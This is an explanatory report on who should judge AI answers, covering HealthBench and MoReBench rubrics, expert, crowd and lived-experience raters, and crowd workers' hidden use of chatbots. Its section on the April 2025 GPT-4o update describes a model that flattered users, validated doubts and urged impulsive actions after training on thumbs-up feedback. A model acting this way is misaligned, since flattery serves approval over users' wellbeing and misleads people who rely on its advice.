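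It is also unclear how much harm the missed endorsements would do. Chi and colleagues did not follow users to see whether endorsement made them feel or act worse, and they note that agreeing with someone who really has been treated unfairly can be the right response. The counsellors knew only the user's side of the story, so they could identify agreement but could not tell whether the user deserved it.

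### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This behaviour is known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows how user feedback can affect both a model's training and the decision to release it.

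During training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users' feedback sometimes favours answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report a test in which it removed only the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

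Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' results and released the model. It finished the rollout on 25 April, began to withdraw the update three days later, and wrote that the decision to release it "was the wrong call".

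These testers were experienced model designers rather than clinicians. They had spent a long time with earlier versions and knew the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Even so, they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. They gave only a vague warning, and OpenAI had no procedure for weighing it against a favourable user test. The company has since said that it will block a release over such warnings even when the metrics are good. It has also added tests for sycophancy so that future warnings don't have to rely on a tester's intuition.

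Users' ratings did show whether they enjoyed an answer. The mistake was to treat enjoyment as evidence that the answer was good for them. Someone who wants to stop taking an antidepressant may well give a thumbs-up to "You know your own body best", and that rating doesn't measure what happens two months later.

### How doctors wrote HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well models answer questions about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test for Chinese medical models, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria and a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria include factual accuracy, following instructions and referring the user to care when necessary (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets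 it.

To check this judge, OpenAI had 186 physicians make the same decisions for 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. They made 60,896 individual judgements, covering the 29,511 decisions on which *MeditronFO* later tested its own judge. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which was 55% to 75% depending on the subject. The check is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4.1 judges the thousands of criteria that each apply to only one conversation.

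*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used these data to find out why doctors disagree. The physicians were split in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). This implies a kappa of roughly 0.36, well below the 0.58 that Kumar's three experts reached on empathy, although the rating scales differ.

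Few of the splits came from doctors who were always strict or always lenient: a physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
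| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Doctors could apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question, but not on how it should handle a question that left out something important. "Can I just stop taking it?" is an example of the second kind, because the user names neither the medicine nor the dose. One doctor may picture a patient at low risk and another a patient who has relapsed twice. Adding more experts won't resolve this disagreement, but adding the missing facts to the test case might. However, the three labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how often doctors would disagree with themselves.

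HealthBench has a successor, HealthBench Professional, for questions that clinicians ask in their own work. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the new test has 525 cases and that its scores are adjusted for length, because a longer answer can meet more criteria by mentioning more things. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company uses both tests and that its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model answers.

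Models now do better than the people who write the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024 doctors could still improve a model's answers by editing them, but that by April 2025 newer models outscored doctors. In 2026, OpenAI had physicians write answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's higher for accuracy, completeness and communication. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs. Doctors can still be good judges of answers they could not have written. But a panel of physicians is least likely to catch errors that physicians themselves tend to make, and OpenAI's comparison did not include patients' opinions or outcomes.

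### Can philosophers write a marking scheme for ethics?

Medical criteria can draw on evidence about what harms patients, but *MoReBench* (2025) applies the same method to moral dilemmas, on which well-informed people disagree. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force themselves to eat it. Fifty-three people with a doctorate or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, weighted from −3 to +3, for 1,000 such dilemmas. Another expert reviewed each rubric and could change it, and the research team then checked the result.

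The criteria are meant to assess the reasoning, not the verdict. An invented criterion for the meal might be "Considers whether the friend would want honesty: +2". A criterion that says "Concludes that the user should eat the meal" would defeat the purpose. To test whether the rubrics favoured particular conclusions, experts wrote strong arguments for both sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics did not noticeably favour either side. When two experts independently judged whether AI answers met the criteria, their kappa was 0.75, which suggests that philosophers can agree on whether an argument mentions a consideration even when they disagree about the verdict.

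The rubrics still contain some value judgements, such as which considerations are "critically important" and which only "slightly important". One group of criteria also penalises illegal or harmful advice, although many moral traditions hold that breaking an unjust law can be right.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) question whether the philosophers' rubrics in MoReBench are a fair standard. MoReBench had found that leading models missed many of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar objected that the models had written open-ended answers while the philosophers had written lists. They therefore asked models to write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers' rubrics contained, compared with 68% to 72% for the models' ordinary answers. The number of points found only in the models' rubrics was more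 than twice the number found only in the philosophers'. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

The evidence is strong that some of the models' apparent failures came from how the philosophers worded their criteria, but weaker that models match philosophers at moral reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points when it wrote rubrics, nearly as much as the leading models, but its ordinary answers scored only 54%. Either small models have far more knowledge of ethics than their answers show, or a long list of standard considerations is enough to score well. GPT-5.4 also helped decide which points were unique to one side, and its own rubrics did best in that comparison. A longer list isn't necessarily better,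 because part of a philosopher's skill is knowing what to leave out.

User votes can't replace such criteria. *MoReBench* found almost no relationship between models' scores and their LMArena rankings, but it compared only about 14 models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Objections to relying on experts

How much disagreement among experts weakens the case for paying them depends on its cause. If a test case leaves out a fact, the developer can add it. If the question is vague, as "communicates an understanding" seems to have been for the empathy experts, the developer can replace it with a question about something raters can point to. Some disagreements will remain because the experts have different values or priorities, and for these the developer should keep each expert's answer. A single "correct" label would hide the dispute and penalise a model for siding with the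 minority.

A more serious problem is that experts often come from a narrow set of places. Of MoReBench's 53 experts, 83% were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. The two counsellors in Chi's study came from the same university programme. One of Kumar's experts had trained with another, so some of their agreement may come from shared teaching. Developers can recruit more widely. OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians covers 60 countries, though that is only about four physicians per country. An expert's country matters much less for medical facts than for advice on where to get help, which can be right in one health system and useless in another. *ClinConsensus* deals with this by using 2,500 cases from clinical practice in China, each with 30 physician-curated criteria.

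Recruiting more widely within a profession doesn't help if the whole profession shares a blind spot. The formula for averaging applies to experts too. If a hundred psychiatrists lean the same way, averaging their judgments won't remove the error, any more than it would for a hundred crowd workers, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't cite evidence for its criteria or their weights. It proposes generating rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, so that a reader can trace each criterion to its source. This is an improvement for questions of fact, but professionals write the guidelines too, and a guideline on antidepressants may not cover a patient who is too embarrassed to ring the surgery. To find a profession's blind spots, a developer needs evidence from outside it, such as outcomes for people who followed the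 advice, or the views of patients, who don't always want what their doctors want for them.

### Deciding whether a task needs an expert

Asking whether a *topic* needs experts is too broad, because a single reply raises several questions that call for different judges. For a reply to the person who wants to stop taking an antidepressant, the division might look like this:

| Question about the reply | Best judge | Reason |
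|---|---|---|
| Is its statement about stopping suddenly correct? | Clinicians who cite their evidence | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and most people don't know it. |
| Does it endorse an accusation that the user can't support? | Trained raters, if a trial shows they do better | Lay raters may mistake agreement for kindness. |
| Is it easy to understand? | Users | Their difficulty is what the developer wants to measure. |
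| Did it make the person feel heard? | The person who asked | Others can only guess. |
| How much risk may an adult choose to run? | The public or the people affected, with facts from experts | It is a question of values. |

A small trial can resolve most of the uncertainty about who the best judge is. Suppose three experts and nine crowd workers independently judge the same 200 replies. The developer should first check whether the experts agree with one another clearly more often than they would by chance. If they don't, the question or the test cases need more work before the developer buys more labels from anyone.

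If the experts do agree, the developer can compare their verdicts with the majority of one, three and then nine workers. Suppose a single worker misses 30% of the harmful replies. If the workers' errors were independent, a majority of nine would miss only about 10%. A result near 10% suggests that the errors are mostly random, and pooling the workers' verdicts may be enough. If the majority of nine still misses nearly 30%, the workers share a mistake, and expert judgement is probably worth paying for. The developer should also examine some of the replies where the two groups disagree, because the gap alone doesn't show which group is right. Treating the expert label as correct would have counted the nine workers who overruled it on the Egyptian president as wrong.

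Experts also don't have to read every reply. When a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, crowd workers can screen the replies first and send an expert any that at least one worker flags. If three workers each spot half of the harmful replies, independently of one another, a majority vote catches 50% of them, but at least one worker flags 87.5%. The gain is smaller when workers miss the same replies, so an expert should also check a random sample of the replies nobody flagged.

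## What does lived experience add?

The invented patient who stopped taking an antidepressant was embarrassed, and had twice given up on the surgery's phone queue. A panel of psychiatrists could rate a reply as medically faultless without thinking of either obstacle, while someone who had been in the same position might think of both at once. This is the case for raters with lived experience, which means first-hand knowledge from having been in the situation, condition or group concerned. The argument has three premises:

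1. Some harms are visible mainly to people who have met them.
2. That knowledge changes how people judge an AI's answer.
3. Recruiters can find people who have it.

A developer needs all three to be true. If the knowledge exists but doesn't change people's ratings, the developer pays extra for the same data. If it does change ratings but recruiters choose people who lack it, the panel looks more diverse but still misses what it missed before.

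*Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such knowledge at every stage of development, from choosing the problem to monitoring the system after release. It describes four areas of lived experience: sense of self, health, social and cultural identity, and learning. One of its examples is speech recognition, where researchers found high error rates for Black speakers once they tested the systems on a wider range of people. This supports testing with varied users, but anyone comparing the recordings with the transcripts could have spotted the errors. To test the premises, affected people and outsiders have to judge the same material.

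### What outsiders miss

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two pairs of raters on 1,851 tweets with images, posted by young people in Chicago with links to gangs. The project aimed to detect aggression and grief early enough to prevent violence. One pair was a community member and an outreach worker, whom a local violence prevention organisation had picked for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. The other pair were master's students in social work who had studied the area and its rivalries, observed 20 of the accounts for a week, and practised on 100 posts. The researchers gave the first pair no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn how people in the area understood it.

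| Label | Tweets labelled by each community member | Tweets labelled by each student |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 13.4% and 20.3% | 2.9% and 4.8% |
| Loss | 18.6% and 11.8% | 15.9% and 15.3% |
| Substance use | 12.6% and 12.3% | 11.7% and 17.2% |

The pairs mostly agreed about loss and substance use. They disagreed about aggression in 19% of the tweets, and in about 95% of those, the community members saw aggression where the students did not. Many of the disputed pictures contained hand gestures. In interviews, the community members said that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance to the gang, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. A gesture in the picture did not make the students significantly more likely to label a tweet aggressive. Since both students missed this cue, hiring more students and pooling their votes would probably not have helped.

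When the pairs disagreed about substance use in a picture that showed a joint, the student was nearly always the one who applied the label. But the community members recognised things that general training cannot cover, such as a handmade card of the kind people send from prison, or a drawing of local rappers who had been killed.

However, knowledge may not fully explain the gap in how the two groups labeled aggression. Patton and colleagues point out that a missed threat could lead to the death of someone the community members know, which gives them a reason to label a tweet aggressive when in doubt. The students may have avoided that label when in doubt, so as not to reinforce a stereotype about young Black people. No record shows which posts led to violence, so we can't tell from the study which group was right more often. The community members also disagreed with each other about aggression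 on 13.4% of the tweets, and admitted to choosing the wrong label in some cases.

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025), a larger study, examines ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. In it, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans rated social media comments from 1 to 10. The researchers had classed 175 of the 200 comments as ableist and the other 25 as not.

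| Average rating | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ableist comments: toxicity | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Ableist comments: ableism | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Other comments: toxicity | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Other comments: ableism | 2.23 | 2.25 |

The gap of about one point appears only for the ableist comments, so disabled people were not giving higher scores to everything. But the researchers found many of these comments by searching for posts in which disabled people called something ableist or offensive. Comments that disabled people had already objected to are likely to show a larger gap than a random sample would.

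The explanations are more persuasive than the average scores. One comment read, "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind." A disabled rater replied that many legally blind people have some sight, and that migraines don't come only from seeing. A 2024 Claude model said the comment treated disabilities as "mutually exclusive or monolithic", an explanation that would fit almost any condition. Disabled raters also prevented false alarms. They gave an average ableism score of 1.33 to a comment warning that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism. Claude gave it 6.6, apparently because the comment contained the word.

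These examples support the first premise, though knowledge that starts with the people affected can spread to others. An eye doctor would also have known about partial sight, and anyone who reads the explanation can apply it to the next comment. A developer can therefore ask affected people what to look for and put the answers into a rubric. Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, using surveys and focus groups to list ways language models can harm trans and nonbinary people.

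A study in which every rater belongs to the affected group can't show what outsiders would have missed. In *TIDEs* (Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues, 2025), trans and nonbinary raters labelled 3,479 posts as transphobic or not. They knew coded abbreviations such as "TIM", for "trans-identified male", which hostile users apply to trans women. A model trained on their labels found transphobic posts in a held-out test set better than Perspective, a widely used commercial tool. Their F1 scores, which balance missed posts against false alarms, were 0.81 and 0.74. But the same raters had also labelled the test set, and Perspective was built to detect abuse in general. The result shows that a model can learn these raters' judgements, but not how cisgender raters would have labelled the posts.

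### Does experience change the label?

Raters may have relevant experience but not think of it while working through a list of posts. *Activating the Annotator*, a study by Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, tested this by separately varying whether raters had direct experience of the topic and whether they talked about their lives before they started rating.

The researchers generated 30 posts, ten each on immigration, religion and gender. Each was meant to look harmless to most readers but mean something different to a person from the group concerned. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." The posts contain no slurs or threats.

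The 104 raters were recruited through Prolific and lived in the United States or Canada. Half had direct experience of their topic, according to Prolific's screening questions. For immigration, the two halves were people who had moved to the country and people born there. In each half, 22 people started labelling the posts immediately. The other 30 first read a short scene, such as a heated town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants, and then talked to a chatbot about their own connection to the theme. This conversation resulted in a first-person story that they could reread while labelling.

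Everyone then judged the ten posts on one topic. They rated the harm of each from 1 to 5, explained the rating in at least 50 words, and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt.

| Raters | Felt relevance | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| With direct experience, after the conversation | 3.51 | 3.16 |
| With direct experience, no conversation | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Without direct experience, after the conversation | 3.19 | 3.08 |
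| Without direct experience, no conversation | 2.68 | 2.68 |

Raters with direct experience found the posts more relevant to themselves (3.38 against 2.97) but did not rate them as significantly more harmful. From the table, their average harm rating works out at about 3.04, against 2.91 for the others. The p-value was .61, so if experience made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 61% of the time. This result doesn't support the second premise, but it doesn't refute it either, because a study with 52 people in each group could easily have missed a modest effect.

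The conversation had a clearer effect. It was associated with a rise in harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029) and in felt relevance from 2.94 to 3.35 (p = .041). Going by the published figures, about a fifth of the rise in relevance comes from the mix of topics, because more of the raters who had the conversation judged immigration posts, which felt more relevant from the start. The mix of topics did not inflate the rise in harm ratings.

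Harm ratings rose by 0.40 among people without direct experience and by 0.28 among those with it. One possible reason is that the first group had more to gain from being reminded of their own lives. In a sample of 24 raters' explanations, people without direct experience referred to their own lives in 10% of cases if they went straight to the posts and in 48% if they talked first. Among people with direct experience, the share rose only from 37% to 57%. Raters often drew on experiences the screening had not asked about. Some heterosexual men, for instance, judged the posts on gender in the light of their class or the region where they grew up. However, the difference between 0.40 and 0.28 is small, and the researchers tested each rise separately, not whether one was larger than the other.

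Talking first also made people agree less. Munir and colleagues measured the spread of labels for each post by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of raters who chose label i. H is 0 if everyone chooses the same label and about 2.32 if the five labels are equally popular. Average entropy rose from 1.88 to 2.05. For the posts about gender, the average harm rating hardly changed (2.94 to 2.88), but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 because some people became more worried about a post and others less. A developer who looked only at average ratings would conclude that the conversation had no effect on how people rated these posts.

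A second measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Overall, it fell from 0.111 to 0.066. It rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096, for immigration, the topic with more than half of the raters. The fall therefore comes from religion and gender, where only 12 people with the conversation and 12 without it judged each post. All these values are close to zero, as expected for posts designed to divide readers.

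It is unclear which part of the procedure raised the harm ratings. The scene that introduced the topic of religion describes hostile reviews and a boycott of a bakery that had celebrated a minority's holiday. Reading it could make anyone more alert to hostility, whatever their history, and harm ratings rose most for the posts on religion (from 2.53 to 3.33). No group read the scene without having the conversation, so the study can't separate their effects. People who had spent several minutes talking about their background may also have guessed that the researchers hoped to see that background reflected in their answers. The researchers reply that such pressure should have pushed everyone in the same direction, but the answers spread out. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some people go along with what they think a researcher wants and others resist.

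The stories are another weak point. The researchers compared 12 of them with the conversations and found that 5 contained something the person had not expressed. They found no trace of the story in 44% of the explanations they examined from people who had talked first, and two of these 12 people ended every explanation with the same stock sentence. The posts were also synthetic and chosen to be difficult, so the effect on ordinary material is probably smaller.

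If the main finding holds up, projects that recruit people for their background also need an interface that gives them time and a reason to use what they know. The conversation added about eight minutes to the median session, which is not long if one conversation can serve for hundreds of posts.

*Reflexive annotating* is an alternative in which people consider their own position while they label. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. The workers highlighted passages, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and explained the connection. One Black woman tagged her gender in the job advertisement but her ethnicity in the beauty advertisement, a difference that a single form at recruitment would not have shown. Another worker first called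 the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. The study had no comparison group, so she might have noticed this on any second reading. The tags were also unreliable. One worker explained at length how an advertisement excluded people on low incomes, then tagged the passage "gender".

### Finding people who know

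Recruiting people by category on a platform is cheap and usually accurate. The screening in *Activating the Annotator* matched what people later said about themselves in 97 of 104 cases. The other seven people reported direct experience, although the screening had put them in the group without it. Five of the seven were among the 12 people in that group recruited for the posts on religion.

Accurate categories can also be too broad. For the posts on gender, any woman counted as having direct experience, so a heterosexual woman and a nonbinary person fell into the same group when they judged the claim that there are only two genders. This could be one reason the screening made so little difference to the harm ratings. In the Chicago study, one of the two students was African American, like most of the young people who had written the tweets, but she didn't know what the gestures meant, and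 she too used the aggression label far less than the community members did.

Recruiting for the knowledge itself is therefore better. The Chicago researchers asked an organisation that already worked in the neighbourhood to nominate people. In related work, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, hired young people formerly involved with gangs. Lameiro and colleagues met each candidate beforehand to find out how familiar they were with online transphobia. A developer with less time could give applicants five difficult examples and hire those who can explain something the others miss.

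Recruiting people with lived experience takes longer than posting a task on a crowd platform. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) ruled out crowd platforms for the Chicago tweets because the work needed local knowledge and the posts could expose the young people who wrote them. Stigma can make recruitment harder still. *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021) describes a struggle to find Tamil speakers, even in Europe and the United States, because people feared that others would assume they were LGBT+. After a long search, the researchers found volunteers who were LGBT+ or allies. People with the most to fear from exposure are the least likely to sign up, though they may know the most about the abuse.

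When few such people are available, recruiters can send them only the material on which their knowledge matters. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from what was visible in a picture, whether students and community members would disagree about it. The model did much better than chance after 50 examples. Students could then label the posts where it predicted agreement and pass the rest to community members.

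### When users and professionals want different things

People with lived experience don't always find more fault with an AI than others do. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic workers ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 and a person posing as a chatbot about difficulties at work. Nine of the 11 preferred the AI. They could ask it anything without fear of the consequences, and many could otherwise turn only to friends and family, who had sometimes hurt them.

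A counsellor who coaches neurodivergent job-seekers then reviewed the answers and was more worried. She found that the AI made unfounded assumptions, often treated the user as if they were not autistic, and gave some potentially harmful advice. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024), the AI told one user who wanted to make friends to walk up to people and start talking, which many autistic people find very uncomfortable.

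The workers and the coach were partly answering different questions. The workers knew whether the chatbot felt safe to use and whether they would come back to it, while the coach had seen what happens when people follow such advice. Neither could say how this advice would turn out, because the study did not follow the workers afterwards. With only 11 workers and one coach, it also can't show how often workers and coaches would differ. Both findings are useful to a developer, because the chatbot's tone and availability are worth keeping and its assumptions need fixing.

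Later work suggests that this tension continued after GPT-4. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by autistic users and found benefits, such as help with organising tasks and managing emotions, but also risks. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) reports that many autistic users value AI advice as objective and non-judgmental, although some have found that models jump to wrong conclusions about them. Some felt they had to tell the model they were autistic to get relevant advice, which is a problem if the model then falls back on stereotypes.

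For mental health, the most useful comparison would have clinicians and patients judge the same AI answers. A study of AMIE, an AI system that conducts diagnostic conversations, has a similar design. As Gautam and colleagues describe it, specialist doctors rated AMIE above primary care doctors on 28 of 32 measures, and actors playing the patients did so on 24 of 26. Actors can judge whether a doctor seemed to listen, but they haven't had the symptoms or tried to follow the advice for a month. Kumar's study of supportive conversations involved people with real problems, and experts' ratings agreed only weakly with how the replies had made those people feel. However, they were not psychiatric patients, and the helpers' replies did not concern treatment. To learn what patients can add to the evaluation of answers about antidepressants, a developer could ask psychiatrists and people who have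 stopped taking the drugs to mark the same replies, then compare the problems each group finds.

### One person's experience

A common objection is that no individual can speak for a group. The trans and nonbinary raters in Lameiro's study initially disagreed about 543 of the 3,479 posts, or 16%. The writer of one post wondered why people call someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One rater took it as an insult to a trans woman, the other as a clumsy defence of a trans man. They settled on "transphobic" because either way, the writer was judging someone's gender by their looks. The raters discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a label, and added notes to some of the hardest cases so that users of the dataset can choose a different one.

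The objection rules out some uses of lived experience but doesn't affect others. Suppose that 30% of people who have stopped an antidepressant would notice a certain problem in a reply. The chance that at least one of ten such people notices it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If a developer used the same ten people to estimate how many would notice it, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way. A small panel can therefore be used to find problems, and a larger sample can then measure how common they are.

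Experience can also mislead. Someone who stopped their tablets without trouble may think the warnings are exaggerated, and someone who had a terrible time may think any reply that discusses stopping is dangerous. Both can reliably describe what happened to them, but their experiences are a poor guide to the average risk. Clinicians can be misled too, since patients who stop successfully may never come back to tell them. Gautam and colleagues, who argue strongly for using lived experience, warn against treating people's accounts as a direct and unfiltered source of truth, because culture and circumstances shape how people understand what happened to them.

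Two people with similar backgrounds can also draw opposite conclusions. In Arzberger's study, one woman said that a beauty advertisement promising "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took the same line to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. Both reactions help a developer understand how the line affects readers, but they don't settle whether the advertisement is fair. To decide that, the developer has to choose a standard and defend it.

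### The cost to the people who share it

Drawing on lived experience can be painful for raters. Some crowd workers in Arzberger's study found it hard to revisit memories of discrimination, and a white woman said she felt guilty about her advantages. Others gave one- or two-word answers, which the researchers interpret as a way of withdrawing from an intrusive task. Several raters in *Activating the Annotator* disclosed discrimination or insecure immigration status to a chatbot as part of a labelling job that paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour.

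Labelling abuse also exposes these raters to much more of what gave them their knowledge. Lameiro's four hired raters read an average of about 870 posts each, nearly half of them transphobic. The researchers paid them $20 an hour, explained the likely effects of the work beforehand, encouraged frequent breaks and let them stop at any time without penalty. They also treated the raters as members of the research team, and the raters added to the written guidelines and discussed how others might use the data. Such measures cost little compared with the salaries of the engineers who will use the labels.

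Developers can reduce the burden further by not asking raters how they know something. A rater can explain why a reply would be useless to someone embarrassed about their medication without revealing whether they have been in that position. The developer then can't tell which explanations come from experience and which from imagination, but may not need to if the explanations can be checked on their merits. One of Arzberger's workers had never faced discrimination in hiring but said he could "easily" put himself in the position of someone who had. Raters' backgrounds matter more when the developer wants to report what a particular group thinks.

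### Experts, crowds and lived experience compared

The three kinds of rater make different mistakes, so adding raters of a second kind is often more useful than adding more of the same kind. The entries describe tendencies, so a short trial on the developer's own material is a better guide for a particular task.

| Raters | What they detect | What they miss | What they cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Factual errors, breaches of good practice, and harm in a pleasant-sounding reply, such as agreement with an unfounded accusation | Obstacles that people don't mention to professionals, and errors that the whole profession shares | High hourly rates, a small pool, and often a narrow range of countries |
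| Crowd workers | What ordinary readers understand and like, and obvious errors once several people's answers are pooled | Specialist errors, local codes, and harm to groups that few of them belong to | Little per judgement, but several people have to judge each item |
| People with lived experience | Coded insults, false assumptions about their lives, and advice that is correct but unusable, such as "ring the surgery" when nobody answers | How common a problem is, risks that they happened to escape, and the experience of others in the same group | Slow recruitment, time to draw out what they know, emotional strain and a risk to privacy |

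## How much of the data is really written by people, and can models fill the gaps?

Recruiting people who have stopped taking an antidepressant adds their experience to the data only if they write the answers themselves. Many workers can now use a chatbot while they work, and a buyer who sees only the finished text can't easily tell who wrote it. This matters most when the buyer wants a person's own opinion or story, since a worker who uses a chatbot to look up a fact may give a more accurate label.

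### What workers admit, what researchers notice and what detectors estimate

The first estimate dates from June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and summaries that ChatGPT generated. Depending on the confidence threshold, the classifier labelled 33% to 46% of the new summaries as AI-written. The sample contained only 46 summaries, so the true share could plausibly be between 20% and 61%.

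In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 720 Prolific workers and measured AI use in three ways (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Some workers had no restrictions, while others read a direct request not to use AI and could not paste text.

| Measure of AI use | No restrictions | Direct request, pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|
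| Classifier's estimate | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Workers' own reports | 15.8% | 9.1% |
| Clear traces, such as an implausibly short working time or pasted text from ChatGPT's website | 10.9% | 0% |

Each measure has a different weakness. Of the 31 workers whose traces showed AI use, only 11 admitted it, so self-reports are probably too low. The traces miss careful workers, and they fell to zero partly because blocking pasting also removes the evidence of pasting. The classifier can mistake a person's writing for a model's. It also needed older human summaries for comparison, which a developer with a new question doesn't have.

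Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* that 34% of the people they surveyed on Prolific had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers written with such help. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used AI sometimes and fewer than a tenth used it very often. The most common reason was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many turned to AI when the instructions were unclear.

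*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed researchers who buy crowdsourced data. Of 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had observed AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience the figure was 60%, perhaps because they recognise AI text more readily or have run more studies. Both figures count a researcher who noticed one suspicious answer the same as one who found hundreds, so they don't measure how common AI-written answers are. The survey also probably attracted researchers already worried about the problem. Nine of its 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill it in.

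The platform may matter more than any overall average. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and logged what participants typed and pasted. They estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific had used AI for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm any individual case. None of these studies examined the data that AI developers buy.

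### Dismissed for using AI to train AI

Most of what is known about developers' own suppliers comes from journalists. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor, who had used AI and said they had "just needed a little boost", shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Some of these projects involve more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document, but Cox doesn't give the number of dismissals, so the report doesn't show how common the practice is.

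Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it removes people immediately once it confirms a violation. Violations are hard to confirm, however. A document for contractors who check their colleagues' work forbids AI detection tools because they are unreliable. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. The document also tells them not to explain their suspicions, since that would help cheats avoid detection. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that an honest contractor whose style resembles a chatbot's gets little explanation to respond to.

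Because of undisclosed AI use, a developer may pay an expert's rate for text that its own model could have written far more cheaply, then train on it as expert work. Undisclosed use also undermines evaluation, because if the people checking an AI judge let a chatbot choose for them, high agreement with the judge shows only that two models agree. Human answers can be worthless too. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

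### A thousand people, far fewer viewpoints

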